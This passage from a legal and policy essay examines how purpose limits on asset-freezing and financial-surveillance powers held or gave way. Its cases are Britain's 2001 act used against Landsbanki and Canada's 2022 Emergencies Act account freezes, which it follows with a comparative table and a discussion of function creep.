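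The Icelandic report also argues that the freeze was unnecessary. It says that a notice Britain's Financial Services Authority had issued to Landsbanki on 3 October already hindered all transfers of money out of the UK. If so, the danger of assets leaving was smaller than the Treasury's memorandum implied. The freeze probably still added some protection, because a regulator's notice to a bank would not normally bind other people who held the bank's money, or the Icelandic authorities that had just taken control of the bank. Section 4 does not require a freeze to be necessary, although a court might have considered necessity under human rights law.

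The Treasury defended the freeze by arguing that Iceland had discriminated between savers by nationality, which it called unlawful under the rules of the European Economic Area, the single market that Iceland shares with the EU. It said it wanted to keep the bank's assets in Britain until the position of British creditors was clearer. The Treasury gave this banking reason openly and never claimed that Landsbanki had any link to terrorism.

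The House of Commons Treasury Committee examined the episode in April 2009 and found, as summarised in UK Parliament's *Report on Icelandic banks* (2009), that the use of the act "clearly had considerable implications" for Iceland's efforts to keep its financial system working. This criticism concerned the freeze's consequences and would stand even if the order was lawful. The committee also thought Darling's public comments about Iceland's intentions had seriously damaged confidence in Kaupthing, the last solvent Icelandic bank, but it saw no evidence that Kaupthing would have survived without them.

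The Icelandic government agreed with the committee about the freeze. Its ambassador in London wrote to all 646 members of the Commons and 738 members of the Lords to say so, according to the Icelandic Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Iceland responds to UK Treasury Select Committee's report in a letter* (2009).

### Was it misuse?

In October 2008, an article on Lib Dem Voice, a website for supporters of the Liberal Democrats, argued that the government had misused the act. "Anti-terrorist legislation should be used against terrorists," it said, and a government that wants the same powers for something else should ask Parliament for them openly. One reader replied that Part 2 of the act never mentions terrorism. Another, Tony Greaves, called the anti-terrorism complaint a red herring and blamed the government's habit of bundling unrelated measures into a single bill.

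The readers were right about the law, and the Lords committee that examined the order in October 2008 also noted that Part 2 contains no explicit reference to terrorism. Two years later, during a debate on a new terrorist assets bill, a minister said that the bill's powers should not be confused with those used against the Icelandic banks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Bill [HL]* (2010).

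The author still had good reason to complain about how the power became law. The government introduced the bill within weeks of the September 11 attacks and asked Parliament to pass it quickly. On 27 November 2001 a minister told the Lords that Parts 1 and 2 contained "new measures to combat terrorist financing", according to Hansard (2001), the official record of debates. A member who relied on that description would not have expected the Treasury to use Part 2 in a dispute over savings accounts.

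### The warning in 2001

Lord Goodhart, a Liberal Democrat, foresaw the problem in general terms. On 28 November he proposed adding the words "involving terrorism" to the economic part of section 4, so that action harming the economy could trigger a freeze only if it involved terrorism (Hansard, 2001). He said the clause as drafted was "extraordinarily wide". He imagined a Japanese company choosing between Britain and Switzerland for a new car factory. If the Swiss government won the factory by offering a tax break, it would have acted to the detriment of the British economy, and the Treasury could in theory freeze payments to Switzerland.

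Goodhart expected ministers to reply that the wording was old. It came from a 1964 act, which continued emergency powers from 1939. But the 1964 power was much narrower. If a foreign government ordered someone to hand over money, gold or securities, the British government could forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to comply. The phrase about detriment to the economy did little harm in the 1964 act because it applied only to such orders. The 2001 act repealed the old power and reused the phrase without that restriction.

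Other members disagreed about whether the breadth was a fault. Lord Renton pointed out that the bill's long title, the formal summary of its contents, listed the freezing of assets separately from terrorism. He thought Goodhart's words would regrettably limit the government's ability to protect the economy. Lord Elton disagreed, arguing that "emergency legislation should be restricted to the emergency to which it relates", because Parliament scarcely considers any other powers it grants in a hurry. Lord Hylton wanted to use the power against dictators who hid stolen money in London.

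Lord Kingsland, a Conservative, proposed a compromise that would have let the Treasury act against economic harm only if the conduct behind it was unlawful or intended to cause that harm. His version would probably have protected the Swiss tax break.

Lord McIntosh, who answered for the government, described the clause as a way to take "swift unilateral action to freeze terrorist assets". His main example was Abu Qatada, a cleric accused of links to bin Laden. He argued that European Community law, world trade rules and the European Convention on Human Rights would prevent abuse, and that Parliament would have "very severe" control because it had to approve each order. None of these constraints limited the power to terrorism. Parliament also approves an order only after the money is frozen, and in Landsbanki's case it did so nearly three weeks later.

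Section 4 became law without either Goodhart's or Kingsland's wording. Goodhart's two words would have ruled out the Landsbanki order. Kingsland's version might have allowed it, because the Treasury claimed that Iceland was breaking European rules, but the Treasury would have had to defend that claim in any legal challenge.

McIntosh's description of the clause could not have the same effect, because British courts consult ministers' statements about a bill mainly when the wording of the act is unclear, and "detriment of the United Kingdom's economy" is broad rather than unclear. Legislators who want to confine a power to a particular emergency therefore have to do so in the section that grants it. The title of the 2001 act did not protect Landsbanki from a freeze, and it made the freeze more damaging by linking the bank with terrorists.

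### The freeze on Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun

In January 2016, the Treasury used the Act's other ground for freezing assets, a threat to life, against two Russians. A public inquiry under Sir Robert Owen had just found that Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun poisoned Alexander Litvinenko in 2006 with polonium-210, a radioactive substance. Litvinenko was a former Russian security officer who had become a critic of the Russian government. In *The Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2016* (2016), the Treasury said it believed that people living outside the UK had taken action that threatened the lives of UK nationals and residents, but it did not call the killing terrorism.

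The killing was nearly ten years old by then. *Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2016 Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2016) records that ministers presented the order as a response to the gravity of the inquiry's findings. The act allows a freeze in response to action that "has been" taken, and the Treasury does not have to show that the danger continues. Ministers had presented the power as a way to cut off terrorists' funds, but it could also be used to penalise two men whom a British court had not tried.

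According to Hansard (2018), the inquiry also found a "strong probability" that Russia's security service, the FSB, had ordered the murder, and that its head and President Vladimir Putin had probably approved it. Section 5 would apparently have let the Treasury list them too, if it reasonably believed those findings, but the Treasury froze only the assets of the two men who had carried out the poisoning. Its reasons for stopping there were presumably diplomatic, since the act did not require it to stop.

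The Treasury extended the freeze beyond its two-year limit with a second order in January 2018 and a third in January 2020. The minister who presented the third order told the Commons that it was there "to ensure there was no gap" (Parallel Parliament, 2020). But each renewal required a minister to justify the freeze to Parliament again.

On 13 January 2022, shortly before the third order expired, the government listed both men under its separate human rights sanctions, and their assets stayed frozen. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022), from the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, cites the killing as a serious violation of the right to life. The freeze now rested on a law whose subject matched the government's reason for it. Parliament has not narrowed the 2001 power, and section 4 was still in force in August 2026 and did not require a link to terrorism.

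## Canada's account freezes under the Emergencies Act in 2022

Canada's Parliament wrote a narrow definition of a security threat into the Emergencies Act in 1988, whereas the British Parliament refused in 2001 to limit its new freezing power to terrorism. In February 2022 the Canadian government used the act to make banks freeze about 257 accounts linked to protests against COVID-19 rules. It ended the emergency after nine days. A public inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring the emergency, but two courts have since ruled that it had no legal basis for doing so and that the order to banks violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the case.

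### What Parliament changed in 1988

The older law, the War Measures Act, let the federal cabinet take exceptional powers by proclaiming that a "real or apprehended" war, invasion or insurrection existed. The proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that it did, so judges could not question the claim. The government used the act in October 1970, after separatist militants in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in response to criticism of the old law and its use in that crisis.

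Under the new act, the cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that a "public order emergency" exists and requires special temporary measures. The definition has several parts:

1. There must be a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The part of that definition at issue in 2022 covers activities that support "acts of serious violence against persons or property" for a political, religious or ideological goal.
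2. The threat must amount to a national emergency, normally an urgent and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceeds the capacity or authority of a province.
3. No other law of Canada can deal with the situation effectively.

The cabinet must also consult the affected provinces. If only one province feels the effects, that province must first say that it cannot cope.

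The government must give both Houses of Parliament its reasons for the declaration within seven sitting days and ask them to confirm it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Government Invokes the Emergencies Act*, the declaration initially lasts 30 days. Both Houses must also approve any extension. A parliamentary committee then reviews how the government used its powers, and a public inquiry examines the whole episode.

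Most of these conditions are triggers rather than purpose limits. The Canadian act defines the threat in advance, whereas in US emergency declarations the president describes it himself. Parliament also meant judges to enforce the definition. The original bill would have let the cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Legislators changed this to require "reasonable grounds", and the minister responsible, Perrin Beatty, said the change would let people challenge a declaration in court.

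### The protests and the declaration

On 28 January 2022, truckers and their supporters reached Ottawa to protest against a new vaccination rule for cross-border drivers and pandemic restrictions generally. By 14 February, about 500 vehicles filled the city centre, and residents had endured weeks of horns, exhaust fumes and harassment. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the busiest, the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, which police cleared on 13 February after a week.

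The most alarming incident was at Coutts, a border crossing in Alberta, where the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, arrested 11 people on 14 February. They seized 14 firearms, body armour and a large supply of ammunition. Four of those arrested were charged with conspiracy to commit murder.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency the same day, the first use of the act. The proclamation gave five reasons. Two concerned actual or potential violence, and the other three were economic: harm to the economy, to relations with trading partners and to supplies of essential goods.

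### How the economic order worked

The cabinet issued two sets of rules on 15 February. The first, the Emergency Measures Regulations, banned public assemblies likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or movement, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. It also banned travelling to such an assembly, with some exceptions, and giving or collecting money or other property to support one.

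The second set of rules governed how financial firms treated people who broke the first. Under the Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), a "designated person" was anyone "engaged, directly or indirectly," in one of the banned activities. Unlike most freezing laws, the order neither listed names nor assigned an official to list them, so the definition applied automatically. As worded, it covered both a truck driver blocking a street and someone who sent him $50 for diesel.

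Banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms, crowdfunding platforms and payment companies then had three main duties:

1. They had to check continually whether they held property belonging to a designated person, or controlled by or for one.
2. If they did, they had to stop dealing with it and stop providing that person with financial services. Existing insurance policies could continue, except on vehicles used in a banned assembly.
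3. They had to tell the RCMP or CSIS "without delay" that they held the property, and pass on any information about transactions involving it.

None of this required a court order. A bank could not easily tell which customers were parked outside Parliament, so section 6 of the order let federal and provincial institutions give financial firms information if doing so would help apply the order. The RCMP used this section to send banks names from its own investigations and from the Ontario and Ottawa police.

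The order also barred civil proceedings against a firm "for complying" with it. A customer whose bank had frozen the wrong account might have argued that a mistake was not compliance, but a court would have had to decide. The bank therefore had little reason to leave an account open when it was unsure whether the order applied.

The order lacked several safeguards found in other freezing laws. It did not provide for notice, an appeal or a licence to withdraw money for food and rent. It also did not exempt joint accounts, so it could cut off a protester's spouse who had stayed at home.

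### Nine days

Between 15 and 23 February, the RCMP gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and entities. As a result, the institutions froze about 257 accounts, an average of four to five per name. Moneyness (2024), a blog about money and payments, gives a total of 280. The additional accounts may be ones that banks identified themselves, which the order also required them to freeze.

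From 17 to 21 February, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency declaration on 21 February. By the next day, when the motion reached the Senate, the RCMP was telling banks that it no longer believed the people it had named were breaking the rules. The order applied only to someone who "is engaged" in a banned activity, so a protester who went home was no longer a designated person. But the order did not say who should decide whether someone had stopped, and in practice customers depended on the police to tell the banks that they had.

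The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, three weeks before it would have expired and before the Senate had voted on it. The need for Parliament's approval and the time limit may have influenced that decision, but neither ended the freezes directly.

It is hard to tell how much the freezes helped end the protests. The government credits its emergency measures with bringing the crisis under control, and the threat of losing access to money probably persuaded some people to leave. But the police operation took place the same week and would have cleared the streets of anyone who stayed.

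### An inquiry and two courts

Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, heard from Trudeau and eight other ministers. He reported on 17 February 2023 that the government had met the threshold for using the act. He also observed that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable people to disagree.

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. He admitted he had leaned the other way when the case began. If he had been at the cabinet table, he wrote, "I may have agreed that it was necessary to invoke the Act." On 16 January 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision.

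Rouleau examined the circumstances and how the government had responded, whereas the courts decided whether the declaration was lawful, and the appeal judges noted that his opinion did not bind them. Still, the inquiry, which the act required, gave the people who were suing evidence that they would have struggled to get on their own. It had obtained the final memorandum to Trudeau, an email from the head of the RCMP and evidence from CSIS, and Mosley allowed two civil liberties groups to use this material over the government's objection.

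The government had also asked the court to dismiss the case because the emergency was over. Mosley heard it anyway, partly because a future government might otherwise take similar measures without guidance from the courts. If he had accepted the government's argument, measures taken in a short emergency could have gone unreviewed.

Such rulings are unusual. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary on the appeal from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, notes that common law courts have normally deferred to governments that declare emergencies.

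### Why the threshold was not met

The main dispute on appeal was over what "serious violence" meant. The government argued that it meant anything beyond minor acts such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. The Federal Court of Appeal held that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm, as the criminal law defines it. Violence against property could include wrecking critical infrastructure but not merely blocking it. Otherwise, the judges wrote, the government could declare an emergency over protesters who blocked a pipeline or a railway line.

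The government also argued that Parliament had borrowed the definition from a law about intelligence-gathering, so the cabinet should be free to read it differently. Mosley had some sympathy with this argument, because he thought people might reasonably consider a definition designed to restrain a security service a poor test for emergency powers, but he could not rewrite the statute. The appeal judges added that emergency powers are far more intrusive than the powers of an intelligence service, so a lower threshold for using them would make little sense.

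There was little evidence of serious violence. Coutts was the only clear case, and police had dealt with it under ordinary criminal law before the proclamation. CSIS had concluded that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada. The cabinet was free to disagree. On 14 February the country's top civil servant asked for another assessment, but the government acted before anyone had written it. In a memorandum to Trudeau, she recommended using the act but warned that the memorandum's conclusion about the threat "may be vulnerable to challenge".

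The government also failed to meet the requirement that existing laws be inadequate. The head of the RCMP had written in an email that police had "not yet exhausted all available tools". The Criminal Code already made it an offence to block a highway in order to intimidate people, or to disobey a court injunction. Police in Ottawa had enough legal powers but too few officers, and freezing bank accounts did not add officers. Most provinces had told Trudeau that they could manage, and the government did not answer them in its written reasons.

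On appeal, government lawyers argued that the criminal law on riots only helps police suppress disorder that has already begun. They may be right, but the government did not include this argument in the reasons it gave Parliament in 2022, and the judges refused to let it add the argument later. The duty to explain a declaration to Parliament therefore made it harder for the government to defend its decision in court on new grounds.

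More broadly, the government argued that it had to act on incomplete information and should not have to wait until someone was killed. It said its measures were targeted, proportionate and time-limited. The appeal judges agreed that cabinet deserves considerable deference when it decides whether to use its emergency powers. But cabinet has that choice only once the facts meet the act's definition, and precaution cannot replace missing evidence.

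The government seems to have lost the case because Parliament had defined "threats to the security of Canada". Mosley wrote that the government's other reasons, including the economic ones, would have been enough if the term had been left undefined. The blockades did damage the economy, and under Britain's 2001 act, economic harm by foreigners can justify a freeze without any violence. The Canadian government used the freezes against the same protests it had described in its proclamation, not for a hidden purpose, but the courts found that it had not met the conditions for using the power at all.

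### The search of bank records

The courts also found a breach of section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects against unreasonable search and seizure. Mosley held that the order had made banks act on the government's behalf, so the Charter applied to what they did. Customers reasonably expect their banking records to be private, so forcing a bank to hand those records to police was a search. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of bank records in *Miller*.

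A search can be lawful if there are proper grounds for it, but an RCMP superintendent confirmed under cross-examination that the force needed only a "bare belief" that someone was a designated person and did not have to meet any objective standard. Mosley also objected that the order applied throughout Canada and gave people no way to contest being treated as designated.

Mosley also considered the freeze itself unconstitutional. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court found decision to declare emergency fell short of Emergencies Act* reports that the government argued a freeze was not a seizure because it had not taken the money. Mosley replied that most people would consider it a seizure if they could no longer use their own bank account.

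The Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the order breached section 8, but its own summary of the ruling, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), mentions only the searches, which were the reports that banks had to make to the police and the government's sharing of information with banks. The court accepted that the government had a pressing objective, but the scheme was "ad hoc and fraught with confusion" and made banks disclose customers' property on a "reason to believe", without a warrant or specific procedures. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) describes the ruling as also covering the freezes. The court's summary is the safer guide, so it would be wrong to assume that the appeal judges treated every emergency freeze as an unconstitutional seizure.

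These rulings did little for the people whose accounts had been frozen. Two of them, Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, were among those who sued, but they waited almost two years for a decision and had regained access to their money long before it came. If the rulings are not overturned, they will matter mainly in the next emergency.

### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The government asked the Supreme Court of Canada in March 2026 to hear its appeal. A spokesperson for the justice minister said the government wanted to keep the tools it needs to protect Canadians, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). The court agreed on 22 October to hear the appeal. The docket in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the court also allowed cross-appeals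 by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation. Written arguments are due between February and May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date.

The Supreme Court has agreed to hear an appeal, but the earlier rulings stand until it decides, so the declaration remains unlawful for now. The Court could reverse that finding, for example by giving the cabinet more freedom to interpret "serious violence". It could also settle whether a freeze is a seizure, since the frozen accounts appear in the court registry's summary of the case.

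The two sides disagree more about the law than about the protests. According to Droit-inc's *La Cour suprême se penchera sur la Loi sur les mesures d'urgence* (2026), the civil liberties association accepts that police had to dismantle the blockades but objects to the use of emergency powers to do so.

### What outlasted the emergency

The cabinet later made one part of the economic order permanent. Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, collects reports from banks and other businesses, much as FinCEN does in the United States. Under the order, crowdfunding platforms and payment companies had to register with FINTRAC if they held a designated person's property, and to report suspicious and certain other transactions. These duties ended with the emergency. About two months later, in April 2022, the cabinet amended the ordinary money-laundering regulations to bring both kinds of business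 under FINTRAC's rules.

The permanent rules apply more widely than the emergency ones. Crowdfunding platforms now have to register because of their business, whether or not any protesters use them. A reasonable argument for this is that these platforms can move large sums across borders, and a bank handling the same money would have to report on it. But a measure introduced against a few blockades now also covers platforms that raise money for medical bills and local sports teams.

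This expansion was lawful because the cabinet used regulatory powers Parliament had already given it under the money-laundering law, so it did not need an emergency or a new vote. For the same reason, the rulings against the emergency declaration do not affect the new rules. Although the Emergencies Act's expiry date could end the temporary duties, it could not prevent the government from reintroducing them under another law.

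Information about the customers may also have been kept after the freezes ended. The order did not require the RCMP or CSIS to delete what banks had sent them, FINTRAC to delete the reports it had received, or banks to remove any note that police had once named a customer. It is unclear how many banks kept such notes or whether the notes have affected anyone's later applications for a loan or an account. A bank has some reason to keep them even after unfreezing an account, because money-laundering rules require it to judge how risky its customers are.

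## Where the limits held, where they gave way, and why

Canada's government lost in court because Parliament had defined the threat that justifies an emergency, but the protesters had their money back long before the judges ruled. Most of the seven laws have a similarly mixed record. The table's last column shows how officials or legislators departed from the original purpose: through broad original wording, amendment, broad interpretation, transfer to a recipient not bound by the limit, or breach.

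| Law | Main limit | Who could check use | Who could sue | Remedy | Outcome | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act | Statement of purpose; $10,000 cash threshold | FinCEN; Treasury inspector general | Businesses that must report; customers rarely | Audit recommendations; interim injunctions against a $200 threshold | No finding of a forbidden purpose; access rules broken; uses grew | Broad wording; amendment; recipients |
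| Section 6103 (tax records) | Closed list of uses, with conditions for each | IRS; courts | Groups representing taxpayers | Injunctions, after 47,289 disclosures | About 42,695 breaches, by a judge's count; mass transfers stopped | Broad reading, partly upheld; breach |
| EU-US payment data agreement | Exclusive-purpose clause; limits on means | Europol; overseers; joint reviewers | Individuals, though none had by late 2021 | Overseers block searches before results leave | No forbidden purpose found in the last two reviews; two late deletions | Breach of the deletion rule only |
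| US emergency economic powers act | Exclusive-purpose clause; limits on means | Congress; courts | People and firms that a measure harms | Injunctions and final rulings, some before any harm | Limits on means often held; purpose clause rarely tested | Broad wording; broad reading, partly rejected |
| Terrorist-financing freezes | Terrorism as the purpose, with no agreed definition | UN committee and Ombudsperson; courts | Listed people | Delisting or annulment, often followed by a new legal basis | Spread from the Taliban to drug cartels | Broad wording; amendment; breach |
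| British act of 2001 (Landsbanki) | Trigger; limit on who can be listed | Treasury; Parliament | Listed bodies | None from a court; Treasury lifted the freeze | No finding of a breach | Broad wording |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | Trigger with a defined threat | Parliament; public inquiry; courts | Account holders; civil liberties groups | Rulings about two and four years later | Declaration unlawful; appeal pending | Broad reading, rejected |

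None of the rulings still in effect depends on a finding that officials had a forbidden purpose. Officials lost because a request lacked an address, because a statute didn't mention tariffs, or because they had too little evidence of violence. The trade court's ruling on the drug tariffs came closest to relying on such a finding, but higher courts replaced its reasoning.

### Do limits on means bind better?

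The US emergency economic powers act limits both means and purpose, so it is the best place to compare the two kinds of limit. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) notes that Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the act's list of permitted actions does not include tariffs or duties. He could establish that by reading the list, without assessing whether the tariffs served their declared purpose.

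The Landsbanki case is evidence against relying on limits on means alone. The British act limits who can be listed, and the Treasury stayed within that limit because the bank and the Icelandic authorities were foreign. The act lacked the required link to terrorism that Lord Goodhart had proposed and ministers had resisted. The $10,000 threshold in the Bank Secrecy Act rules is also a limit on means, and it has lost most of its real value to inflation.

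A better explanation may be that a limit binds when an outsider can check compliance from a document. Many limits on means can be checked this way, but so can some other limits. For example, Canada's definition of a security threat is a trigger, and judges enforced it by comparing the evidence the cabinet had with the statute's wording. Administrative Law Matters describes such legal constraints as objective, since they either exist or they don't. Purposes are harder to check because an official can have several at once and write down only the lawful one.

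Limits on means have a weakness of their own, because drafters can exclude only the misuses they think of.

### Outside checkers and the words they enforce

The US Treasury holds both the Bank Secrecy Act database and the EU-US payment data, and both contain records about many people whom nobody suspects of a crime. Overseers of the payment data blocked 114 searches in three years, while FinCEN didn't keep accurate track of which agencies had signed agreements to use the Bank Secrecy Act database. The EU-US agreement also has an exclusive-purpose clause, whereas the Bank Secrecy Act has only a statement of purpose. But the US emergency economic powers act has an exclusive-purpose clause too, and it has done little to limit how the powers are used where nobody outside the government checks each use. That suggests the overseers matter more than the clause.

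The overseers' influence depended on leverage. The European Parliament had already rejected one agreement, so the Treasury had a reason to accept overseers who could block its searches. The inspector general can only recommend changes to FinCEN. The UN Ombudsperson is in between, because his recommendations are usually followed but governments can ignore his questions.

The Canadian case is the strongest evidence that precise wording helps limits hold. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, Parliament used narrowly defined terms in the Emergencies Act to constrain the executive. Justice Mosley ruled against the government, but he wrote that its reasons would have been enough if the act had left the threat undefined, so he would probably have ruled the other way under a looser statute.

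Judges also reached different results on tax records. The federal appeals court in Washington found the written IRS-ICE agreement probably lawful in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but upheld an injunction against the computer matching in September. The court had the same power over the government both times, but only the matching broke the conditions in the tax code. Britain's Parliament could also have ended the Landsbanki freeze by withholding its approval. It approved the freeze, and opponents had no breach of the act to point to.

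A purpose limit therefore seems to need both precise wording and an overseer with the power to enforce it. The overseer needs a rule to enforce, and officials can ignore even a precise rule if nobody can stop them.

### Who benefits from a late remedy?

Remedies usually came too late to help the people whose cases led to them. ICE had the addresses before any judge intervened, and Yassin Kadi spent 11 years on the UN list. Even a quick court victory can bring little relief. Lower courts ruled against President Trump's tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled.

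Later targets can fare better than the first ones. The Washington appeals court kept the requirement that the IRS notify the trial judge before it sends more addresses. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, the judges said that unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy". Advance notice can't undo the disclosure of the first 47,289 addresses, but it gives some protection to taxpayers whose addresses haven't been sent.

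Courts have a long history of acting late in emergencies. *Holmes on emergencies*, an article about the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, describes how he wrote opinions first upholding emergency rent control and later invalidating it. A judge who waits until a crisis has eased has better information about the danger, but the delay hurts the people affected early on.

The British terrorist-financing freezes show that later targets can also lose their protection. Parliament raised the threshold for long freezes after the *Ahmed* ruling, then lowered it in a law that replaced the earlier one at the end of 2020. The ruling had depended largely on what Parliament had authorised, so Parliament could change the outcome by legislating.

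A ruling based on constitutional rights is usually harder for legislators to undo. National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* reports that the Canadian appeal judges found violations of freedom of expression as well as unreasonable searches. If the Supreme Court of Canada agrees, those findings could restrict a future government even if Parliament rewrites the definition of an emergency.

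Some remedies come in time. Judges stopped the TikTok ban before it took effect, and the overseers of the payment data can block a search before anyone outside the Treasury gets the results. In both cases, someone with the power to object knew about the measure in advance. The owner of frozen money normally can't be warned before the freeze, but a judge could see the order before the bank does.

### What expiry leaves behind

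Canada's emergency lasted nine days, but the cabinet soon brought crowdfunding platforms under permanent reporting rules. The emergency order also did not require anyone to delete the information that banks had given the police. The EU-US agreement does set a deletion date, but messages that an analyst has opened can be kept past that date.

The Landsbanki freeze seems to have had much less lasting effect than Canada's order. The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009, and it apparently created no lasting reporting duty. Canada's order probably had more lasting effect because it was also a system for collecting information. A freeze that requires banks to search for customers and report them will create records that remain useful after the money is released.

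Expiry rules often fail to end even the orders made under the US emergency economic powers act. Presidents have renewed the 1979 Iran emergency every year. Congress also extended expiring powers in the Patriot Act, the US surveillance and anti-terrorism law of October 2001. The law professor Adrian Vermeule (2008) recounts in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* that House Republicans insisted on an expiry date for many of the act's more controversial provisions, despite strong objections from the president's negotiators. The provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005, but after several short extensions, Congress made most of them permanent and extended two until 2009.

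The expiry date still gave critics a second debate, when the attacks were less recent. Congress made some changes to address civil liberties concerns before it renewed the provisions, though the critics didn't get most of what they wanted.

### Which of these changes are function creep?

People often use "function creep" to mean any gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) notes in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications use the term every year, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

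A system's "proper activity" is roughly what it is supposed to do. A change is "imperceptibly transformative" if it looks like another small step but turns the system into something different. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, gives the example of a system that controls which workers can enter company grounds. The employer might later use it to track attendance or check whether workers are wearing face masks.

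In Koops's account, function creep differs from ordinary innovation because people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion. People who call a change "creep" are objecting to the lack of discussion as well as to the new use.

FinCEN's bulk access fits this definition well. Giving an agency a copy of the whole database ended the link between each disclosure and a particular investigation, even though it might have looked like a more convenient way to deliver the same reports. Under FinCEN's policy, staff were supposed to weigh the benefits of each request against the risks, but the Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the policy didn't specify who should do this or require them to write down the result. FinCEN could therefore make a major change in access without recording a decision that anyone could dispute.

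The fixed $10,000 threshold may also be an example of function creep. As prices rose, a rule about unusually large payments came to cover the price of a used car without anyone deciding that it should. It is debatable whether this changed the rule's function or only applied it to more payments.

Most of the other changes don't fit Koops's definition because they were publicly known. Trump announced the policy of listing cartels as terrorists on his first day back in office, and Congress voted openly to add intelligence work to the Bank Secrecy Act. Newspapers reported ICE's request for tax addresses months before the IRS sent them. The definition also covers only data-processing systems, so it doesn't directly apply to freezing powers. Koops's narrower meaning is more useful than the common one because it separates changes made without debate from changes that people debated and disliked.

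### Do emergency powers only grow?

Many civil libertarians think emergency powers work like a ratchet. In their view, the executive gains power in each emergency and afterwards gives back only some or none of it, so it starts the next emergency with more power than it had before the last one.

Vermeule and another American law professor, Eric Posner, criticised this claim in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), arguing that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets these powers rise but stops them from falling. They also doubted that a ratchet would necessarily be bad. They thought that long-term changes in technology and population more plausibly explained the growth of executive power, and that their opponents ignored trends in the other direction, such as the expansion of individual rights.

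Three of the seven laws support them, because legislatures passed these laws to take powers back. Congress closed off much of the access to tax records in 1976 and narrowed the president's peacetime economic powers in 1977, and Canada replaced the War Measures Act in 1988. But Congress took 60 years to narrow the economic powers it had granted, and Canada took 18 years to replace its law after the crisis that had discredited it.

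The US emergency economic powers act also has something close to the missing mechanism. The president can declare an emergency without any vote, but since the *Chadha* ruling, Congress has usually needed a veto-proof majority to end one. This makes the act's powers much easier to invoke than to end, though it doesn't prove that emergency powers always grow.

Vermeule's later article disputes the related belief that frightened legislators give the executive whatever it wants. Three days after the September 11 attacks, the White House had asked for authority to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", but Congress authorised military force only against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harboured them. The following month, the administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review, but Congress allowed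 only seven days and added a right to go to court.

In his third example, Tony Blair's government responded to the London bombings of July 2005 by trying to raise the maximum period for holding terrorism suspects from 14 days to 90, but lost the vote in the House of Commons.

These examples show that a legislature can write a narrow limit in a hurry. But three statutes are a small sample, as Vermeule admits, and governments may ask for more than they expect to get. In the British debate of November 2001, ministers got the broad freezing power they wanted. The limit on the American authorisation of force has also weakened since Vermeule wrote. In 2014 President Obama's administration relied on the authorisation for air strikes against Islamic State, arguing that the group had grown out of al-Qaida.

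### When the legislature votes for more

Posner and Vermeule's work suggests that a legislature's vote to expand a power can be democratic revision, in which elected representatives reconsider a purpose in light of new facts, rather than a failure of the original limit. Mark Tushnet, a law professor, had worried that politicians use emergencies to push through policies they already wanted. Posner and Vermeule replied in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) that emergencies can also break up an unjust status quo, as when the American Civil War led to the end of slavery and the Great Depression to social security. They thought voters might also pay more attention to public affairs in a crisis, which would make political tricks less effective.

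On this view, Congress did nothing improper when it opened the Bank Secrecy Act reports to intelligence analysts in 2001, because the September 11 attacks had given it new information about terrorism and it changed the law openly. This is a strong argument against treating every expansion as an abuse, since a legislature that could never revise a purpose would be stuck with an earlier generation's priorities.

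The argument is weaker if legislators don't understand what they are voting for. Ministers described Britain's 2001 freezing power as a measure against terrorist finance, although its text allowed much more. Parliament voted for the words the Treasury later used against Landsbanki, but had little chance to consider that kind of use. Koops's concern about unacknowledged change applies here, even though his definition is about data systems.

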